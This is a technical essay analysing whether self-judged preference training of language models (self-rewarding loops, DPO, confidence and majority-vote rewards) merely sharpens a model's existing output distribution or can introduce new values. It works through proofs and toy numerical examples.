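# Whether self-judged preference training only sharpens a language model's existing output distribution

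## Self-judged preference training and the claim that it only sharpens

In self-judged preference training, a language model scores or ranks its own responses, and training reinforces the ones it prefers. The method appeals to developers because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, and its quality may limit how good the model can become. Researchers disagree about what the method does to a model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) sets out one influential account, in which the method "sharpens" the model by making it more likely to give the responses it already rates highly, without adding new information. If that is all it does, a model that learns from its own preferences might become more consistent or more extreme in what it favours, but it is hard to see how it could come to favour anything new.

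### Language models and preference training

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. It does so by assigning a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the prompt and the response so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt make up the model's response distribution. To generate an answer, the software usually draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

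Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text. Preference training comes later and uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to people's choices and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty, whose strength is written β, keeps the new response distribution close to a reference distribution, normally that of the model before this stage.

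Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model itself so as to minimise, on average over the pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

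Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the reference model, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction divides a response's probability under π by its probability under π_ref. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly contribute most to it.

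This procedure aims at a distribution in which each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reward that the preferences imply, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to the reference model. The formula is the same whoever supplies the preferences. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of a course on this kind of training that most modern DPO already uses labels from a strong model instead of human ones, and having a model label its own responses is a small further change.

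Even the modest claim that preference training moves probability toward preferred responses holds for the ideal solution but may fail in a given run. The DPO formula depends only on the gap between the two responses, so, as Lambert points out, the preferred response can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses it faster. The probability they both lose goes to responses that nobody compared.

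### The self-judging loop

The best-known version of self-judged training comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions with good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. They call the result M1, and it is the model that self-judged training starts from.

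1. A language model writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
2. M1 answers each prompt four times, by random sampling.
3. M1 grades each of its answers. A judging prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks for a short justification and a score out of five, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the scores vary from one attempt to the next, M1 grades each answer three times and the average counts.
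4. The answer with the highest score and the answer with the lowest become a preference pair. If all the scores are equal, the prompt drops out.
5. DPO trains M1 on the pairs, which yields M2.

M2 then generates and grades its own answers, and training on the resulting pairs produces M3. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. Yuan and colleagues found that the model improved across rounds at both following instructions and grading, though they expected the effect to level off.

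Two features of this loop bear on whether it can introduce new values. First, the judge changes. M1's verdicts supply the pairs that train M2, and M2's verdicts supply the pairs that train M3, so a tendency the model picks up in one round can affect what counts as a good answer in the next. Second, although the model judges its own answers, the loop also has outside influences. People wrote the first examples and the five criteria, and the researchers kept a grading example only if its scores put the answers in the same order as human raters had. In the main experiments, a separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2, a model from another company, compared successive versions to help decide when to stop DPO training. If M3 applied a standard that Llama 2 had lacked, the judging prompt would be the natural first place to look for its source.

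A second family of methods uses the model's confidence as the reward instead of a written verdict. In Intuitor, the method of *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the model answers a question several times and the training software measures how confident it was while writing each answer. This measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and a flat distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Training then makes the more confident answers more probable. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards of this sort from those based on agreement among samples, such as a majority vote, which treats the most common final answer as correct. Both are confidence rewards, while a grade or comparison that the model gives when asked for one is a judgement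 reward. All of these are self-rewards, as opposed to external rewards, which come from something outside the model, such as a known answer, a program test or a human label.

A confidence reward is computed from how the model already answers. A judgement reward comes from asking the model a further question in a different prompt, and its reply may not match how it usually answers. For example, a model can write flattering answers most of the time and still give flattery a low grade. The most emphatic recent statement of the sharpening view therefore cannot be assumed to cover judgement rewards. He et al. conclude that confidence-type rewards work by "amplifying existing preferences rather than discovering new knowledge", but they studied tasks with checkable answers and expressly excluded general-purpose self-grading, as in Yuan et al.'s loop, from their analysis. By "preferences" they also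 mean leanings toward particular answers, such as one solution to an equation over another, which have little to do with values.

### Why improvement is puzzling

The sharpening account began as the answer to a puzzle from information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. According to the data-processing inequality, if someone computes B using only A and random noise, B carries no more information about a third thing, X, than A did. For example, enhancing a blurred photograph of a number plate may make it easier to read, but it cannot recover a digit that left no trace in the photograph.

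Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the theorem to self-training round by round. Let P_t stand for the model after round t and X for the ability it is meant to acquire. The model generates its own data and trains on them, so the next model depends only on the present one and on chance, and

$$I(P_{t+1}; X) \le I(P_t; X)$$

The result holds for any training method that adds no outside information about X. New data or a check against true answers would violate this condition. Yet models trained on their own judgments often improve, at least for a while.

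Huang and colleagues argue that a model has "hidden knowledge" because it can often judge whether a response is good more reliably than it can produce a good one. Training the model on its own judgments reduces the computation needed to produce the responses it judges to be good, and requires no new information.

Researchers dispute how much the inequality forbids. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. An unlimited observer could work out everything about chess from the rules, so by that standard the program learned next to nothing. They argue that for any real learner, the strategies stored in the trained network are information that computation created. The comparison with self-judged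 training is imperfect, because the rules of chess decide who won, while a model that grades its own essays has no comparable external check. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) defends the limit but grants that extra computation can improve access to the information within it. Both papers accept the theorem and differ largely over whether to call something new if it was implicit all along but out of reach. The same question arises with values. A person who works out what their principles imply for a case they had never considered has learned something, even if a perfect reasoner would have known it from the start.

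The theorem also falls short of the conclusion people draw from it, because it only limits information about a specified target X. In mathematics X is the correct answer, but for values it is unclear what X would be. Suppose that some unusually good answers among a model's early samples happen to be solemn in tone, and that over several rounds the model comes to grade solemnity itself as a merit. Every round satisfies the inequality, because chance carries no information about anything outside the model, yet the model ends up favouring something it did not favour before. The theorem allows a closed loop to change what a model favours, but not to gain more information about, say, what people want than the starting model already had.

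### Four claims in one phrase

"It only sharpens" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. An invented example helps distinguish them. A user shows the model a weak poem and asks whether it is good. Suppose the model has only three possible responses, with the starting probabilities below, and gives them the scores in the third column when asked to grade them. The last two columns show the ideal result of training, calculated using the rule given earlier with β set to 1. For the confidence reward, r is the logarithm of the response's starting probability, so the rule squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

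| Response | Starting probability | Model's own grade | After a confidence reward | After a judgement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm praise | 60% | 1 | 78% | 7% |
| Praise with one criticism | 30% | 3 | 20% | 27% |
| Frank criticism | 10% | 5 | 2% | 66% |

Sharpening in the narrow sense means that probability concentrates on the responses that were already most probable, while their order stays the same. This happens in the confidence column, where praise led before training and leads by more afterwards. Sharpening in the broad sense means that probability moves toward whatever the model's self-reward scores highly, even if it was improbable before. This happens in the judgement column, where the order is reversed. Huang and colleagues use the broad sense, defining sharpening as any process that tilts a model toward responses with greater self-reward, and they count a model's verdicts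 as a judge among the self-rewards. Their theorems, however, treat the special case in which the reward is the response's own log-probability, which is sharpening in the narrow sense. The reassurance that "the model just becomes more like itself" belongs to the narrow sense, and extending it to cases that fit only the broad one needs a separate argument.

Training on its own output does not by itself make a model sharpen, even in the narrow sense. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, with no selection among them, the expected change is zero. In its experiments, the sharpening came mostly from training on the same data more than once, and the rest came from top-p sampling, a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step. With top-p at 0.95, any token that already has a probability of 95% or more becomes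 certain. A sharper model produces such tokens more often, so the effect reinforces itself. Yuan and colleagues also sampled their candidate answers with top-p, at 0.9. The proof covers plain imitation of samples and does not carry over directly to DPO, but when a self-judged model's output grows more uniform, it is worth checking the sampling settings before attributing the change to the model's judgments.

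A third claim is that training brings out no response that the starting model would not have produced. Taken literally, this is almost trivially true, because a language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, however small. In practice, the claim is about coverage, meaning how much probability the starting model already gives to the responses that training aims at. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the claim testable. If training merely concentrates probability on each prompt's existing answers, it should not turn a wrong majority answer into a right one, and it should not systematically solve problems on which no sampled answer was right. The paper reports that its own method did both, using 32 attempts per problem to measure what the model could do before training. However, an answer with a probability of one in a hundred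 will be missing from 32 samples nearly three times in four, so the starting model may have been able to produce a right answer even if none appeared in the samples.

The fourth claim, from information theory, is that the training adds no information. This can be true even if training reverses the order of responses or produces responses that no feasible amount of sampling would have turned up. The example of solemnity shows that it can also be true when training changes what the model favours.

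### Three grades of new value

A value here is a standard that a model applies with some consistency, across wordings and occasions, when it ranks options or chooses between them. This definition takes no position on whether language models are conscious. Some philosophers would prefer a stricter one. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) holds that a stable pattern of output is not yet a value, and that values must belong to an agent's model of itself and constrain how it represents reasons. But the paper does not require consciousness for the self-model either, and it accepts that values may come from teaching, since no human being creates theirs from nothing. Experiments can test whether a model has values in the looser sense, which still differ from habits. Writing long answers is a habit, but a model that ranks an answer higher because it is long is applying an evaluative standard.

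A new value is then a standard that guides the trained model but did not guide the starting model. A value can be new in this sense to three degrees.

The weakest is a reversed ranking, where the starting model put one option ahead of another and the trained model does the opposite. In the poem example, the model used to choose praise and now chooses frankness. Its grades reflected this standard from the beginning, but now its writing follows the standard too. Sharpening in the broad sense readily produces such a reversal, although sharpening in the narrow sense excludes it.

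In a stronger case, training extends an old standard to new cases. Suppose the starting model's answers consistently condemn cruelty to dogs, but its answers about lobsters change with the wording of the question. After training, its answers condemn cruelty to lobsters just as firmly, and for the same reason. People could disagree about whether this is a new value or a discovery about the old one, much as they disagree about whether AlphaZero's strategies were already in the rules of chess. Either way, training has produced a stable answer about lobsters that the starting model didn't give.

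The strongest is a standard that the starting model would not have applied under any judging prompt, hypothetical case or invitation to reflect. A fixed judge seems unable to reward such a standard deliberately, since asking it for grades already questions it. If one arises, it would more likely come from a judge that changes between rounds, accidents of sampling, training's side effects on cases outside the training data, or something that people put into the loop. Such a standard is also by far the hardest to establish, because nobody can put every possible question to a model. An experimenter can report only that a search of a certain breadth found no sign of it before training, and a cleverer question might have found it.

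## Proofs for the case where the reward is the model's own probability

The sharpening account is easiest to prove when the self-reward is just the probability the starting model assigns to the response. Huang and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability, log π(y|x), which turns a product of token probabilities into a sum. The response the starting model was more likely to write still gets the higher reward. Computing this reward takes one pass of the model over the response, so the model never has to grade anything.

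Training on this reward aims at the starting model's favourite, meaning the response to which it gives the highest probability. Huang and colleagues call a trained model π̂ (ε, δ)-sharpened if

$$\Pr_{x}\left[\hat\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\right]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

where y*(x) is the starting model's favourite response to the prompt x. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the trained model must give the favourite at least 90% of the probability on at least 95% of prompts.

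### Why a model needs training to find its own favourite

The starting model already determines the most probable answer to every prompt, so training toward that answer requires no outside information. Finding it can still take a lot of computation. Suppose a user asks whether lying is wrong, and the model has one stock answer that begins with "Always", with a probability of 40%, and six answers that begin with "Sometimes" but give different reasons, with a probability of 10% each. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, starts with "Sometimes" because that word has a probability of 60%, against 40% for "Always". It can then only reach an answer with a probability of 10%, so it misses the most probable one.

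Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response if that response has more than half of the probability. Otherwise it can fail, as it does here. A real model has far too many possible responses to check them all, and finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is guaranteed to find it in time polynomial in the response's length. Computing the probability of a given response is quick by comparison. Training uses this difference by searching in advance and storing the result in the network's weights, so a single draw afterwards usually produces the most probable response.

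The proofs assume that the model's most probable response is a good one. Huang and colleagues support this assumption with sampling experiments on mathematics and other tasks with known answers. A question such as whether lying is wrong has no answer key, and the most probable response to it may just be the most common phrase.

### How many samples it takes

Huang and colleagues measure the cost of sharpening by the number of responses that an algorithm has to draw from the starting model. The algorithm can read off the probability of each response it draws but cannot otherwise look inside the model. The cost depends on coverage, which they express as

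$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

One divided by a response's probability is the average number of draws needed to get that response. The coefficient is therefore the expected number of draws needed to get the favourite, averaged over prompts, and a high value means poor coverage. In the lying example, it takes 2.5 draws. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If 99 favourites each have a probability of 50% and the hundredth has a probability of one in a million, the coefficient is about 10,000.

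They then prove a lower bound. For some families of models, any algorithm of this kind needs a number of samples of at least the order of

$$\frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1+\log(C/\epsilon))}$$

to give the favourite more than half of the probability on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Here C is a ceiling on the coverage coefficient and |Π| is the number of different models that training has to choose among. Leaving the logarithms aside, coverage that is ten times worse requires ten times as many samples, and halving the share of failures requires four times as many. This gives a precise form to the claim that training brings out only what the starting model would have produced anyway: if a learner depends on drawing the favourite, it cannot reliably promote one that almost never appears.

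A simple algorithm comes close to this bound. For each prompt it draws N responses and keeps the most probable one, then fine-tunes the model to imitate the responses it kept. Huang and colleagues prove that this works when N is roughly C_cov/ε, if the network can represent the distribution of the kept responses. It doesn't matter how much more probable the model's top response is than the others, because the algorithm keeps it whenever it is among the N draws. A variant that draws more responses for harder prompts gets below the bound, which assumes the same number of draws for every prompt.

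### KL-penalised training and the power distribution

The other algorithm that Huang and colleagues analyse uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For a given prompt, training looks for the distribution q that maximises the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model:

$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The solution is the rule behind DPO, and its derivation is short. Define a candidate distribution

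$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the formula for J, the terms in π cancel and leave

$$J(q)=-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi^*(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

The sum is the KL divergence between q and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals π*. The last term does not depend on q, so the best choice of q is π*, whatever the reward.

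Now let the reward be log π(y). Since e^(log π(y)/β) equals π(y)^(1/β), the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi(y)^{1+1/\beta}}{Z}$$

Tomihari and Sato (2026) point out in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that this is the power distribution, which other researchers had already used as a target for sampling without training. The power distribution raises each response's probability to the power α = 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1.

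With β = 1, the power is two. Suppose a model has three possible responses, and each round's model supplies both the reward and the reference distribution for the next round.

| Response | Start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | less than 0.01 |

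The order of any two individual responses never changes, however many rounds follow, because raising positive numbers to the same positive power preserves their order. The training therefore sharpens the distribution in the narrow sense.

Repeated training can stop short of a single response if the penalty always refers to the starting model, rather than to a reference that is updated each round as in the table. The reward still comes from the latest model. If the latest model is the starting model raised to the power a, the next is the starting model raised to the power 1 + a/β. With β = 2, the powers are 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. Training therefore settles at the distribution in the second column of figures, where the first response has probability 0.66. When β is 1 or less, the power grows without limit.

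β must also be smaller when the most probable response has only a narrow lead. To make that response 99 times as probable as the runner-up in one round, β must be about 0.125 if the two start at probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, but about 0.007 if they start at 0.30 and 0.29. For this algorithm, Huang and colleagues therefore need to assume that the most probable response leads the runner-up by some minimum ratio on every prompt. Fine-tuning on the best of N does not require this assumption.

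These calculations treat each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts. The theorems therefore assume that some setting of the weights produces the ideal distribution on every prompt. Their guarantees apply only to prompts of the kind used in training, so they would not cover a change in how a model talks about honesty caused by training on arithmetic.

### Finding a favourite that sampling would miss

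The extra assumption in the reinforcement-learning approach can be worth making, because a learner does not always have to draw the favourite response to find it. Huang and colleagues show this for XPO, a version of DPO that works in rounds and adds a bonus for exploring the possible responses. The number of samples XPO needs depends on how hard the family of models is to explore, and no longer on the coverage coefficient.

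The clearest case is a family of simple models in which the logarithm of a response's probability is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of d known features. A learner can work out the weights from how the probability varies with the features, then infer which response is most probable. In this case, the number of samples XPO needs grows polynomially with d, while the number needed for fine-tuning on the best of N may grow exponentially, because the most probable response has to appear among the samples by chance.

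This does not contradict the lower bound, because XPO can look up the probability of any response, including those the starting model never produced. Huang and colleagues still expect poor coverage to make sharpening hard in the worst case. They also acknowledge that the example is artificial, because anyone who knew the weights could produce the sharpened model by scaling them up. They do not prove that real language models have enough structure of this kind for exploration to help.

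Even so, exploration can bring out a response that no feasible number of samples from the starting model would have contained, so training is not always limited to what sampling that model would reveal. That response was still the starting model's most probable one. Both can be true because a response can be more probable than every other and still have a probability of only one in a billion.

### How an attitude can lose while every response keeps its rank

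People who ask about a model's values usually care more about the attitude it expresses than its exact words, and many different responses can express the same attitude. In the lying example, the starting model says that lying is sometimes wrong 60% of the time, spread across six answers with probability 0.1 each. The stock "Always" answer has probability 0.4. With β = 1, training squares these probabilities, to 0.01 and 0.16, and rescales them, which gives "Always" about 73% and the six "Sometimes" answers 27% between them. No response has changed rank, because "Always" was already the most probable single response, but a user who would most often have heard "Sometimes" before training will now most often hear "Always".

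The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is general. Tomihari and Sato compare the power distribution with low-temperature sampling, a common setting that applies the power to each next-token probability separately. For two possible next tokens a and b, with starting probabilities p_a and p_b, their result implies that the odds under the power distribution are

$$\left(\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right)^{\alpha} e^{-(\alpha-1)(H_a-H_b)}$$

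H_a and H_b are the Rényi entropies (of order α) of the continuations after each token. Rényi entropy measures how widely probability is spread, and it equals log k for k equally likely continuations. The formula lowers the odds of a token whose continuations are hard to predict.

In the lying example, the odds of "Sometimes" against "Always" start at 1.5. Low-temperature sampling squares them to 2.25, which raises the share of "Sometimes" from 60% to 69%. The power distribution also squares the odds but then divides them by six, because "Sometimes" leads to six equally likely answers and "Always" to only one. The odds become 0.375, and the share of "Sometimes" falls to 27%. Huang and colleagues regard low-temperature sampling as a rough substitute for sharpening whole responses, but here the two methods change the majority attitude's share in opposite directions.

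A second result from Tomihari and Sato makes it possible to predict which way a trait will go. Let s(y) be any score that depends only on the prompt and the response, such as how flattering the response is. As α increases, the average score changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[s]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\!\left(s,\log\pi\right)$$

The covariance is positive when responses with high scores also tend to have high probability under the starting model. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, it equals p(1 − p)(a − b), where p is the share of responses with the trait, a is their average log-probability, and b is the average log-probability of the rest. In the lying example this is 0.6 × 0.4 × (log 0.1 − log 0.4), or about −0.33, so the share of "Sometimes" begins to fall as soon as α rises above 1. Tomihari and Sato also tested the relationship with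 artificial scores on competition mathematics problems, and power sampling changed each score roughly in line with its covariance with log-probability.

For values, this means that a trait's frequency in the starting model is a poor guide to how sharpening will affect it. Sharpening favors an attitude expressed in a few set phrases over one expressed in many ways, even if the second is more common. It also favors short answers, since each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. If a model became more dogmatic after such training, the cause might be that dogmatic answers are more predictable, even if the model never ranked dogmatism above nuance. Sharpening in the narrow sense can therefore reverse which attitude the model usually expresses, even though it never reverses the ranking of individual responses.

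### Majority voting

A majority-vote reward groups responses before it scores them. In each round, the software draws N responses, finds the most common final answer, and gives a reward of 1 to responses with that answer and 0 to the others. By the formula for the optimum, an ideal update multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If p is the majority answer's share, its new share is

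$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three rounds. If the vote in the lying example were between "Sometimes" and "Always", "Sometimes" would win and rise from 60% to 80% in one round. The log-probability of each response is also a confidence reward, but using it on the same starting model lowered "Sometimes" to 27%.

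He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share converges geometrically to 1, meaning that the combined share of all other answers eventually shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. In the limit, the trained model gives only responses that end in the initial majority answer, and those responses keep their original relative probabilities. For example, if the starting model reached that answer by algebra twice as often as by trial and error, the trained model does too.

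The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same in every round and that every update increases its share. The proof requires a slightly stronger version of the second assumption, that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the ideal. The combined share of the other answers shrinks at the stated rate, by a factor approaching e^(−1/β) per round (about 0.37 when β = 1), only if every update covers the whole distance. Real training takes one gradient step at a time and moves more slowly. The theorem also assumes that the reference distribution is updated every round. If the penalty were instead tied to the starting model, with β = 1, an answer that began at 40% would stop at 64%.

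The assumption that the majority never changes comes close to assuming the conclusion. He and colleagues defend it by arguing that, with enough samples, the most probable answer wins the vote, and rewarding that answer only extends its lead. They found no change of majority in a small check that used 1,024 samples a round, but their standard setting is eight, which is few enough for chance to matter. If a model has two possible answers, with probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less probable one wins a vote among nine samples about 38% of the time. A few such wins early in training could make it the more probable answer, and the same process would then push its probability toward 100%. Chance can therefore change the model's most probable answer, though the new one is most likely to be an answer it already gave often.

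The paper's broader conclusion, that all confidence rewards sharpen the initial distribution, has weaker support. For rewards other than majority voting, He and colleagues sketch a proof that relies on more probable responses always earning more reward. Total log-probability meets this condition. Average log-probability per token, which the sketch also covers, does not when responses differ in length. For example, a response of two tokens with a probability of 50% each is more probable as a whole than one of ten tokens with 80% each, at 25% against about 11%, but the longer response has the higher average. With β = 0.25, the ideal update reverses their order and makes the longer response nearly three times as probable as the shorter one.

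He and colleagues acknowledge that self-certainty, the reward used in Intuitor, also fails the condition, because an improbable response can score well on it. They still expect self-certainty to concentrate the model's output, but for different reasons, and their theorem does not identify which response the model would settle on.

### Whether the starting model's influence fades

If majority voting ends with the starting model's own majority answer, the starting model determines the outcome. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to prove the opposite, that dependence on the starting model decays exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper presents this as an explanation of why loops like that of Yuan and colleagues succeed. However, its proof replaces the model's written grades with log π(y|x), the same kind of reward as in the theorems of Huang and colleagues.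 Each round's model supplies the reward and the reference distribution for the next round.

The theorem limits how often the final model lacks confidence. After T rounds with n comparisons each, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

$$\frac{S+D}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\quad\text{where } S=\sqrt{1/c}\ \text{ and }\ D=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

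Here γ is the smallest lead, on a logarithmic scale, that any round's favourite has over its runner-up, and c is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its favourite on any prompt. The starting model enters explicitly through κ₀, another name for the coverage coefficient, which is the average of one divided by the probability of the starting model's favourite. κ₀ appears only in D, which shrinks exponentially with T.

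But κ₀ measures only how confident the starting model was, not which response it favoured. Two models that gave the same probability to opposite answers would have the same κ₀. The theorem also defines success relative to the final model's own favourite response, whichever that is. The disadvantage of starting with low confidence fades, but this can happen even if the final model always favours the same response as the starting model.

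The proof supports this reading. At each step, Fu and colleagues bound how often the new model gives too little probability to the previous model's favourite. The same bound covers the new model's favourite, which must be at least as probable. Whenever an update leaves the old favourite with more than half of the probability, it remains the favourite. The favourite might change on prompts where the update fails, but the theorem only limits how often failures occur and does not predict which response would become the favourite.

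Even the claim about confidence is weaker than it looks. The definition of c includes the starting model, so every prompt's favourite begins with a probability of at least c. This means κ₀ is at most 1/c, and the supposedly stable term S is always at least √κ₀, the value of D after one round. The sum S + D can therefore fall by no more than half, however many rounds there are, and low confidence at the start keeps S large.

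The power distribution shows more directly how repeated training can turn one response's tiny initial lead into near certainty. With β = 1 and no sampling error, a model that starts with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 gives its most likely response more than 99.9% after four rounds. A model that starts at 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 takes eight rounds. Fu and colleagues' measure counts training as successful even if it raises the probability of a prejudiced answer from 50% to 98%, which weakens their suggestion that the result offers protection against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

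## How the mathematics changes when the reward is a judgement

The proofs so far mostly use the model's own probability as the reward. Training loops like that of Yuan and colleagues use judgements instead, which Huang and colleagues consider harder to analyse. But the formula for the KL-penalised optimum holds for any reward, including a judge's scores.

Suppose a model has three possible responses, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and scores them 0, 0 and 3 itself. With β = 1, the ideal update multiplies each probability by e raised to the power of the score, which is 1 for the first two responses and about 20 for the third, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

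| Response | Start | After a log-probability reward | Judge's score | After the judgement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.83 |

The least likely response becomes the favourite, so this is sharpening in the broad sense but not in the narrow one.

A less probable response overtakes a more probable one when its lead in score exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities. For the third response to overtake the first, that threshold is 0.92 points when β = 1. If β is above about 3.3, even a three-point lead is too small. The result therefore depends on the KL penalty and the grading scale as well as the judge's assessment. The formula also idealises Yuan and colleagues' loop, which uses the scores only to pick a best and a worst answer, so DPO training does not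 take into account the size of the gap between them.

### Whether the broad claim can be false

For an ideal update, the broad claim cannot fail. As the penalty weakens, the average reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\operatorname{Var}(r)\ge 0$$

In the example, the average score rises from 0.6 to 2.5. The same would happen if the scores came from a person or a random number generator, so the rise is not specific to self-judgement.

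The formula can also be solved for the reward. For any distribution π* that gives positive probability to exactly the responses the starting model π can produce, the reward β log(π*/π) makes π* the ideal result of training. So if any function may count as the self-reward, every possible change to the response distribution counts as sharpening, including one that introduces an entirely new value.

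The claim is testable only if researchers fix the self-reward beforehand, for example by having the starting model grade responses from before and after training. It could then turn out false, because a DPO run might lower the probability of the preferred responses, or later rounds might follow grades that the starting model would never have given. Huang and colleagues define the self-reward in terms of the starting model. They also state a separate hypothesis, which they call the sharpening mechanism, that the responses with the highest self-reward perform best on the task. This hypothesis is empirical and can fail even when training raises the self-reward as intended.

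### What sampling still limits

Training can reinforce only responses that the model writes, however highly it would have graded others. Yuan and colleagues drew four answers to each prompt. A response with a probability of 20% appears in 59% of sets of four, but one with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in only about one set in 2,500. Even when a rare response does appear, the penalty limits how fast its probability can grow. With β = 1, a lead of three points raises a probability of one in a million to only about one in 50,000.

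Good coverage at the start may not last, either. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the model in small steps. They construct a case in which the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six. Training raises the average reward at every step, but at first it drives the probability of the best response exponentially close to zero. This happens even when the updates contain no sampling error and a KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its starting point.

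A response can lose probability during training even if it has the highest reward. Suppose the best response earns 1 and has a probability of 17%, a decent one earns 0.9 and has a probability of 50%, and many others earn 0 and share the remaining probability. The average reward is 0.62. In the simplest version of REINFORCE, each response has an adjustable number that determines its share of the probability, and each training step changes that number in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.17 × 0.38, or about 0.06, for the best response and 0.50 × 0.28, or 0.14, for the decent one. The decent response's number grows so much faster that the best response loses probability. A self-judging model could likewise come to produce mostly a common, acceptable kind of answer, while the kind it would grade highest almost disappears.

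### What the starting distribution leaves open

The same paper proves that training can avoid this trap if it repeatedly resets the KL penalty's reference to the latest model, at least for simple models with fixed features. Each round then makes a modest change, and the changes accumulate. If r₁ is the score given in the first round, r₂ the score in the second, and so on, the ideal result after T rounds is

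$$\pi_T(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(y)+\dots+r_T(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the judge stays fixed and β = 1, a response that starts with a probability of 0.1% and scores three points above all others rises to 2%, then 29%, then 89% over three rounds. If each round's model grades its own responses, only r₁ comes from the starting model. After ten rounds, the other nine scores in the sum come from later models, and the formula does not limit how far their scoring may have drifted.

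A network also uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts changes its responses to others. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, offers a simple theory of this for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a model on verdicts from a language model, in this case its own. The theory represents each pair of prompt and response as a vector. How probable a response is depends on how far its vector extends in a direction w, and how well the model grades it depends on how far the vector extends in another direction, v, which the wording of the judging prompt selects. DPO on the model's verdicts then replaces w with

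$$w+\frac{1}{\beta}\,v$$

on every prompt, including prompts that nobody used in training. A response that never appeared among the samples can therefore gain probability because it resembles responses that the judge liked.

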